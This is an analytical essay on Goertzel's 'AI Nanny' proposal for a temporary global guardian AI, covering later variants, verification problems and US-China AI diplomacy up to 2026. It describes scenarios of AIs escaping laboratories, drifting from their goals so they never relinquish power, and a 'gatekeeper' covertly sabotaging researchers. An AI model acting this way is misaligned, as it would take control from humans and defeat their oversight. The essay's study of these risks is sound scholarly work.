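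After the AGI Sputnik, the danger would be clearer, but so would the rewards. Some countries might ban AGI while others pressed ahead, and technical progress would be much faster than diplomacy. The two men thought governments might have time to negotiate something like the nuclear treaties only if researchers then ran into severe technical obstacles. They warned that if countries systematically broke a ban, it could be riskier than having none, because it would move the work to "rogue nations" that cared less about ethics.

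If governments couldn't agree to ban AGI even after they had seen it coming, it is hard to see why they would agree to the 2011 essay's plan to put one in charge of the world. Goertzel could reply that a ban would require countries to give up the benefits of AGI, while a nanny would provide many of them. But the nanny would also take away each government's power to decide for itself, and neither the essay nor the paper explains why leaders would accept that.

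The original Sputnik is not an encouraging precedent either. When the Soviet Union launched it in 1957, the United States responded by founding NASA and spending more on science education. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". In both cases the surprise was a rival's success, which made competition seem more urgent. An accident that frightened every country equally might have a different effect.

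### Surveillance and verification

Goertzel treated surveillance mainly as a technical question and relied on Brin's *The Transparent Society* to answer critics who thought it would be too hard. Even if the cameras and software worked perfectly, governments would have to let a foreign or shared system watch their armies, laboratories and intelligence agencies.

Public opinion would be another obstacle. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that people would support a far-reaching surveillance network just to reduce the risk from AGI. They suggested that if such networks became common for other reasons, people might be able to use them to police AGI too. That would avoid building a system from scratch, but each government would own its part of the network and would have to agree to connect it.

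AI might make inspection easier to accept. Shulman proposed that narrow AIs or early AGIs could analyse the information from mass surveillance and wiretaps to make sure nobody was developing anything more advanced. He also suggested machine inspectors that report only treaty violations, which would let a government open its facilities without giving away all its secrets. But the government would have to trust that the machine reported nothing else, much as it would have to trust that an AI Nanny had no hidden override.

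In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, shows how hard this is even for a much smaller agreement. He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Neither side would have to stop or slow down. Inspectors would check records from data centres, which are large enough to find, and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

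Even so, the inspectors might learn how many chips a country had, how quickly it could mobilise them and which sites it used for military work. The inspected country, worried about spying, would restrict their access. The other side would then be less certain that nobody was cheating, and its politicians would demand more access. Better AI analysis would help inspectors catch cheating, but it would also help them deduce secrets from harmless-looking data. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement less likely.

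His historical example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

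Daley's agreement also depends on neither country expecting a short lead to give it lasting control, since a country that expected this would gain from secrecy and have little reason to join. Shulman and Armstrong add that a country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore any punishment. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating before it succeeded. Once running, a nanny would remove these difficulties because it could watch everyone and act at once, but its builders would need a treaty that worked until then.

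### Cooperation up to December 2026

Governments now discuss advanced AI far more than they did in 2011. In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This supports Goertzel's expectation that leaders would pay attention once the risks were easier to see.

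The meetings that followed made uneven progress towards shared control. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to set their own limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay within those limits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI research, and a regular meeting where governments could discuss AI governance. Neither can inspect a laboratory or stop a project, and neither covers military AI. An AI Nanny with the same exclusion would miss some of the projects most likely to threaten it.

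People outside government have asked for much stronger action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted it to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. This is close to the delay Goertzel wanted, except that it would end when those conditions were met rather than after 200 years. The signatories did not propose a machine to enforce the prohibition, and they had no power to impose it themselves.

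Contacts between the United States and China matter most, because a nanny could hardly take charge without both countries. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reports that officials held an AI dialogue in September 2026 even as Donald Trump publicly rejected such guardrails. She calls it the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024.

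Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they agreed to a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements that the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which the article's headline compares to a nuclear hotline.

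Even the name of the technology differed in the two statements. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement still used "AI".

Other coverage was cautious about how far the cooperation would go. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that the two countries shared a risk but that competition still loomed. According to China's account of the talks, in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The nanny would have the same goal, but the article's title describes the opposite of Goertzel's proposal to put a machine in control of humans for a limited time.

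An incident channel could still help a little with the race. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country, a quick warning might prevent the other country from mistaking it for an attack. But the channel would give neither government the right to inspect the other's data centres, and either could stop answering at any time.

National measures have the same limit. The US government could restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because an American company had made it, but it could not have given the same order to a laboratory in China. If both countries passed strict laws, they might slow AI development for a while. But either could repeal its laws as soon as it feared falling behind, and Chalmers's race could start again.

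Going further could take decades, judging by the nuclear precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On the same timetable, American and Chinese inspectors would first enter each other's AI laboratories in 2050. In 2011, Goertzel thought people could build a nanny in a couple of decades, or around 2031.

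## What later writers and Goertzel made of the idea, 2014 to 2026

After 2012, a few writers treated the AI Nanny as one of several ways to control AI worldwide, and changed it to make it easier to build or control. Others described similar guardians without mentioning Goertzel. He defended the nanny again in 2015, but in his more recent writing on AGI safety he argues for spreading control among many people.

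### A guardian that does not improve itself

The fullest reworking is by Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. A local solution makes one AI safe, for instance by confining it or giving it good goals. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They sort the global solutions into four groups:

- **No AI:** governments ban AGI, or something else prevents people from building it.
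- **One AI:** the first superintelligent AI stops anyone from creating another.
- **A net of AIs:** many AIs keep one another in check and act together against any that turns dangerous.
- **Humans inside AI:** people enhance themselves with AI or become part of it.

Turchin and his co-authors define an AI Nanny as a global control system that does not improve itself and can prevent the creation of dangerous AIs. They discuss it mainly in the one-AI group. Their definition is stricter than Goertzel's, since his nanny could still slowly become more intelligent. It also leaves out his 200-year deadline and the mandate to end disease and scarcity.

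They still expect people to live well under a nanny. They rank possible outcomes on five levels, from the survival of a single human up to "infinite good", which only a benevolent superintelligence could bring about. A nanny would probably lead to the fourth level, where civilisation continues much as it is now but with cures for diseases, slower ageing and less crime. Without a deadline, people might never reach the fifth.

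Turchin and colleagues suggest building the nanny from neural networks, a large store of ready-made solutions, and all available data about the world. It would rely more on extensive knowledge than on skill at solving new problems. They argue that it could not easily improve itself because its networks would be opaque, and that it would be too large to escape onto the internet.

Neither safeguard looks reliable. Developers do not fully understand their own networks, yet they keep making better ones by training them from scratch. A nanny that could write training software might do the same without understanding itself. If it escaped, it could copy only the data it needed. Opacity would also make it harder for inspectors to check the nanny's goals.

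The paper describes four levels of nanny:

1. A surveillance network with little intelligence enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI.
2. A large international project builds the data-driven AI, which might also run the surveillance network.
3. A network of narrow AIs acts as "AI police", looking for self-improving AIs and other dangers.
4. A highly intelligent nanny works as Goertzel described.

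Turchin and his co-authors agree with Muehlhauser and Salamon that the fourth would be as hard to control as any other powerful AI. They hope that a weaker nanny could be intelligent enough to police AI research but simple enough for people to control. They don't show that such a middle range exists, and it might not last. Suppose people can control machines up to level 6 on some scale of intelligence, and a nanny needs level 4 to catch secret projects. If better hiding methods raise that requirement by one level every five years, after ten years the nanny will need level 6, the most people can control.

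Another version would put an "AI king" in charge, a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. It would start with human values, so nobody would have to write them down, but everyone would depend on the character of one person. That character might also change, since a copy running 100 times faster than a human brain would experience 20,000 years during a 200-year term.

The paper also concludes that a nanny may require a united world government, and that one is unlikely to appear peacefully under current conditions. It suggests that countries might give up their sovereignty to the United Nations after a disaster, such as a computer virus that used narrow AI to wreck infrastructure around the world. Alternatively, one country might gain overwhelming military power from something other than advanced AI, such as nanotechnology.

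### Building the guardian from narrow AI

Turchin had already proposed, in the LessWrong post *Narrow AI Nanny*, using narrow AI to gain enough power to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. Goertzel's nanny would have goals of its own and work out how to achieve them, whereas a network of narrow AIs could leave the goals to the people running it. One program might track chip sales, another look for unusual electricity use, and a third search published code for dangerous methods.

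Those people would not have to write seven goals that kept their meaning for 200 years, and no program in the network would need to understand the whole plan. But the people in charge could abuse the network, since it could find secret political meetings as well as secret AI laboratories, and it would have no inhibition against doing what most people opposed.

Narrow programs would also make many mistakes that somebody would have to sort out. Suppose ten of a million computing sites hide dangerous projects, and a program catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites. It will find nine dangerous projects and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a second program makes independent errors at the same rates, and investigators visit only the sites that both programs flag, they will have a much more manageable 108 or so sites to visit, but will miss about two of the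 ten dangerous projects.

Turchin and his co-authors write that even narrow AI might give a country decisive power. For example, a program that calculated nuclear war scenarios could show a nuclear power how to attack with little chance of retaliation. They also warn that using an AI to stop another country's AI project could be an act of war, and that building an AI for this purpose might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A guardian made of narrow AI would therefore avoid some of the danger of a powerful machine mind, but its owner might have to threaten or fight a war to put it in charge.

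They conclude that the world lacks the coordination to create a nanny, and they prefer approaches that could spread gradually. One is the researcher Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many specialised AIs together do the work of a superintelligence and could also watch for dangerous projects. The paper cites the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that tools tend to become agents, AIs that pursue goals on their own, because agents are more efficient.

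Another approach is to sell safe AIs with limited abilities so cheaply that few people have a reason to develop anything else. This would weaken the commercial pressure that makes AI development hard to halt, but governments might still want something better than their rivals could buy.

A net of AIs could also police itself, as an immune system attacks cancer cells. It would have an advantage as long as its members together were more intelligent than any rogue AI. If they were 1,000 times as capable as a rogue whose ability doubled every month while theirs stayed the same, they would have about ten months to stop it. But a rogue might release a deadly virus long before it caught up. Turchin and his co-authors think an open network of AI teams might gradually turn into a nanny spread over many computers.

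### Similar guardians in Bostrom, Tegmark and Bess

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers of advanced AI to a much wider public. Goertzel's long review of it, which has the same short title (Goertzel 2015), notes that Bostrom cites the AGI-09 survey, so Bostrom knew at least some of Goertzel's work. Both men had also helped organise a conference on AGI at Oxford in 2012. But Goertzel traces nearly all of the book's main ideas to Yudkowsky and does not suggest that Bostrom took anything from the AI Nanny. The closest proposal in the passages he discusses is therefore better described as similar to the AI Nanny than as derived from it.

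That proposal is an international project to develop safe superintelligence under very tight control. Its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single supervised channel. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations while only one scientist did the work. Like Goertzel's plan, this would restrict who could build superintelligence, but people would enforce the restriction, and the scientists would be watched most closely.

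In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a machine much more like the nanny. His "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another one, with as little interference as possible. It would start by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If researchers still tried to build a superintelligence, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories with nanotechnology.

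Having a single goal would remove the conflicts between Goertzel's seven goals, but the designers would still have to define interference. Erasing one scientist's memory affects fewer people than closing a chip factory, but many would consider it worse. The gatekeeper would also have to keep its goal while improving itself, which Goertzel had thought difficult. It would do nothing about engineered viruses or nuclear war, and Tegmark notes that it would not try to prevent human extinction.

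Tegmark's main text names Goertzel in the scenario after the gatekeeper, the "protector god", a nearly all-powerful AI that secretly improves people's lives while letting them feel in control. It does not mention him in connection with the gatekeeper. Tegmark writes that, apart from the hiding, the protector god resembles Goertzel's "Nanny AI". Both would look after human welfare, but the protector god would be far more intelligent and would have no deadline. Secrecy would also make it less useful, because it would have to let some people suffer to stay hidden, whereas Goertzel's nanny could hand out cures openly.

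*Plan B for Strong AI* (2018) is a draft chapter of *Wisdom at the Brink* by the historian Michael Bess. It too resembles the AI Nanny, but it cites Bostrom and Tegmark and not Goertzel, so it isn't clearly derived from his proposal. Bess imagines "Synthias", friendly robots more intelligent than people in many ways. Authorised humans could overrule them, and the robots could redesign themselves only within narrow, human-supervised limits. Bess admits he does not know how anyone would build such machines.

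Bess tells two stories about who might own the Synthias. In the first, set in 2114, a political party controls all of them and uses them to end poverty and catch people trying to build a superintelligence. The party lets its opponents complain but holds no real elections. In the second, set in 2119, all of humanity owns the Synthias through the United Nations. They detect suspicious hardware purchases, hidden payments and unexplained internet traffic, which human investigators follow up. But the Synthias also propose most laws and policies, and the Security Council usually agrees because their advice makes sense. People could therefore keep the legal right to overrule a guardian but almost never use it.

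| Version | Intelligence | Powers | Term | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's nanny | Somewhat above human | Surveillance, robots, care for people | Up to 200 years | The nanny, within its built-in goals |
| Turchin and colleagues' data-driven nanny | Very broad knowledge, no self-improvement | Surveillance and blocking dangerous AI | No deadline | An international project |
| Turchin and colleagues' AI police | Narrow programs working together | Finding and stopping dangerous AI | No deadline | Left open |
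| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Superintelligent | Persuasion and secret sabotage | Indefinite | The gatekeeper |
| Tegmark's protector god | Superintelligent | Secret help and protection | No deadline | The protector god |
| Bess's United Nations Synthias | Above human in many fields | Surveillance, services, policy advice | No deadline | The United Nations |

Only Goertzel's version has a built-in date for giving up power. In the versions that people control, somebody would have to choose to give it up. Bess finds some hope in Mikhail Gorbachev and his circle, who gave up the Soviet Communist Party's monopoly on power and let the countries of Eastern Europe go their own way. But they believed the Soviet system was heading for economic decline. The owners of a successful guardian, ruling a safe and prosperous world, would have less reason to step down.

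Bess later turned to institutions, proposing in *Planet in Peril* (2022) to change the United Nations gradually over the coming century so that it can coordinate responses to global dangers.

### Goertzel's defence in 2015

Goertzel still defended the AI Nanny in his review of Bostrom. He thought Bostrom exaggerated the danger from AGI and paid too little attention to how it might protect people from other technologies. He cited his 2012 paper as an example, repeating that an "AGI Nanny" could temporarily keep humanity from destroying itself. He admitted that the argument was "not bulletproof" but thought it had fewer and smaller holes than Bostrom's.

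He also made the nanny sound less restrictive. In 2011 it was supposed to hold back superintelligence for up to two centuries. In the review, Goertzel gave no new timetable but said "more and more advanced AGI" would emerge at a measured pace under the nanny, which might manage the transition "to and through" a singularity. This would avoid a long wait, but the nanny would have to supervise machines whose abilities were approaching its own.

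He also suggested a new way that something like a nanny might emerge, partly by itself, if various groups set up AI-powered sousveillance across the internet for their own purposes. This would avoid the need to persuade every government to approve one huge project, but nobody would have chosen the system's goals as a whole, and it might have no majority clause or deadline. For example, a bank looking for fraud and a government looking for spies could each improve their surveillance without ever agreeing on when it should end.

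Goertzel knew that people might find the idea oppressive. He rejected a halt to all dangerous technologies because it would require a global police state, which would be very hard to create, ethically questionable and unlikely to work. In the next paragraph he conceded that the nanny would itself be "a kind of" police state. He thought compassion, material abundance and the pursuit of a good singularity would make it very different from past police states. These might make its rule kinder, but they don't answer his practical objection that a global police state probably wouldn't work.

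Other parts of the review are also hard to reconcile with the nanny proposal. Goertzel criticised Bostrom for wanting a small elite to control AGI and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called this "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few. Goertzel had worked with government agencies in Washington and found it extremely hard to imagine an international group of them carrying out Bostrom's plan. A nanny that governments installed together would face the same difficulty, which may be why a nanny that emerged by itself appealed to him.

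He also guessed that several AGIs developed in the open would prevent disasters better than a single project. The AGIs would have to coordinate and might eventually merge into a mindplex, a kind of shared mind he had written about in 2004. This resembles the net of AIs that Turchin and his co-authors later described. Goertzel's proposal is compatible with a nanny made of many parts, but not with the single machine in the 2011 essay.

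The deepest conflict concerns goals. Goertzel now favoured a theory of "open-ended intelligence" by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They see intelligence as a process of growth in which a mind keeps revising its goals and creating new ones. Goertzel wrote that such a mind may suddenly abandon a long-cherished goal, and that intelligence will find ways around attempts to constrain it.

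Like the goal drift Goertzel had described to Muehlhauser in 2012, this would make it unsafe to count on a nanny to step down on time. He could reply that he was thinking mainly of minds vastly smarter than humans, while the nanny would be only somewhat smarter. He also said that an AGI made to pursue its original goals no matter what would not develop as a child does. That rigidity might be an advantage in a temporary guard, though it would be a defect in a companion to humanity. He made neither argument in the review and did not explain how open-ended minds fit with his plan for a nanny.

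His view of delay was also mixed. He said it mattered a great deal to him personally whether a good superintelligence arrived in 2030 or in 2300, because he would probably be alive for the first date. For humanity as a whole, a delay of a few hundred years might be brief. But he did not find this fully convincing, since people might need an AGI's help much sooner because of environmental damage and other dangers.

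### Decentralised AGI

Goertzel's later work put the open approach into practice. He leads SingularityNET, a platform that uses blockchain to let many people offer and combine AI programs without a central owner. Turchin and his co-authors list it among systems that might spread intelligence so widely that no single agent would be in charge. In his 2024 conversation with Brin, Goertzel also supported having a variety of AGIs hold one another accountable.

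Goertzel explained the safety argument in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, published in his newsletter Eurykosmotron. The article responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. It had appeared by 1 October 2025, when John Clark recommended it in an online forum post, *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*.

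In the response, Goertzel argues that thousands or millions of people with different interests are less likely than a single group to give an AGI narrow, destructive goals. He compares this with open-source software, which he says is often safer than closed software because it is similarly open. In 2015 he had accepted that terrorists or dictators might copy an open AGI and misuse it, but expected them to work more slowly than the international community of developers.

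He also argues that greater intelligence tends to bring greater compassion. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and warmer towards others, he writes, and humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. The comparison is suggestive, but mammals also feed and raise their young, which could explain much of their warmth. An AGI would not have that history, though people might manage to reproduce its effects through training.

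The response does not mention the nanny, though it covers much of the same ground. Goertzel says he is especially worried about the period between early AGI and superintelligence, when rapid job losses could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. He had once wanted a nanny for just this sort of period. He now recommends designing AGIs for compassion and self-reflection, governing them in a decentralised way, and using them early on in education, health care and science to help shape their values.

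One of his reasons is that halting AGI development is "next to impossible by this point", much as he argued in 2011 that nobody could stop technology in general. His greatest fear now is that alarm about AGI will drive the work underground or hand control to a small elite. A worldwide nanny could also put a small elite in charge if its builders kept any power over it, so he has a reason to be wary of his earlier proposal. He does not say whether this fear has changed his mind about the proposal.

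One reader of the response pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about superintelligence built with methods like today's. Goertzel agrees that large language models alone will not become AGI, and his own team is developing a different design, Hyperon. But if Hyperon would be safe and neural networks could still produce a dangerous superintelligence first, he would face much the same timing problem that led him to propose the nanny. Decentralised governance of Hyperon would not stop a company from training a different kind of AI.

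### Statements and discussion in 2026

In January 2026 Goertzel debated control of AI with Jaron Lanier. Salmon (2026), in *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*, reports that Lanier wanted a human to be responsible for whatever an AI does, however autonomous it becomes. Goertzel answered that people could choose to recognise an AI as an autonomous agent without undoing civilisation, if they wrote the new rules wisely.

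Lanier's rule would be hard to apply to the nanny. If it wrongly shut down a hospital 150 years after its launch, its builders might be dead, and if they had designed it without an override, nobody alive could have stopped it. Goertzel's position would let people hold the nanny itself responsible, but they would have no practical way to punish or replace it. Salmon's report does not mention the nanny, and neither man discusses a temporary guardian in it.

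Goertzel later said that safety measures should teach an AI why harm matters as well as block harmful actions. He wanted developers to give AGI compassion and release it with a "decentralized, participatory underpinning". The AI Nanny he proposed in 2011 relied heavily on inhibitions, which would block certain actions whether or not the AI understood why. But someone could accept his newer advice and still build a nanny, either a more compassionate one or one that many people governed together.

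Ten days after that report, Goertzel (2026) wrote *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* as head of the ASI Alliance, a group of decentralised AI projects that includes SingularityNET. At the end, he called alignment, safety and fair access to AI "urgent practical challenges", a view that supporters and opponents of a nanny could share.

Goertzel's last clear defence of the nanny in these writings is the 2015 review. He neither defends nor rejects it in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares or in his reported remarks to Lanier. He may have dropped the idea, or he may still regard it as a fallback and have no reason to mention it while he promotes another approach. The 2015 review shows that he could support both open development and a nanny, so his later enthusiasm for decentralisation is not a retraction.

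There is little sign that other people debated the AI Nanny by name in 2025 or 2026, although they discussed world government, surveillance and limits on superintelligence. The name still appears in reference works such as the Alignment Forum's undated entry on *Nanny AI*, which says Goertzel saw the nanny as a possible "necessary evil". The entry still describes Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper as "to be published".
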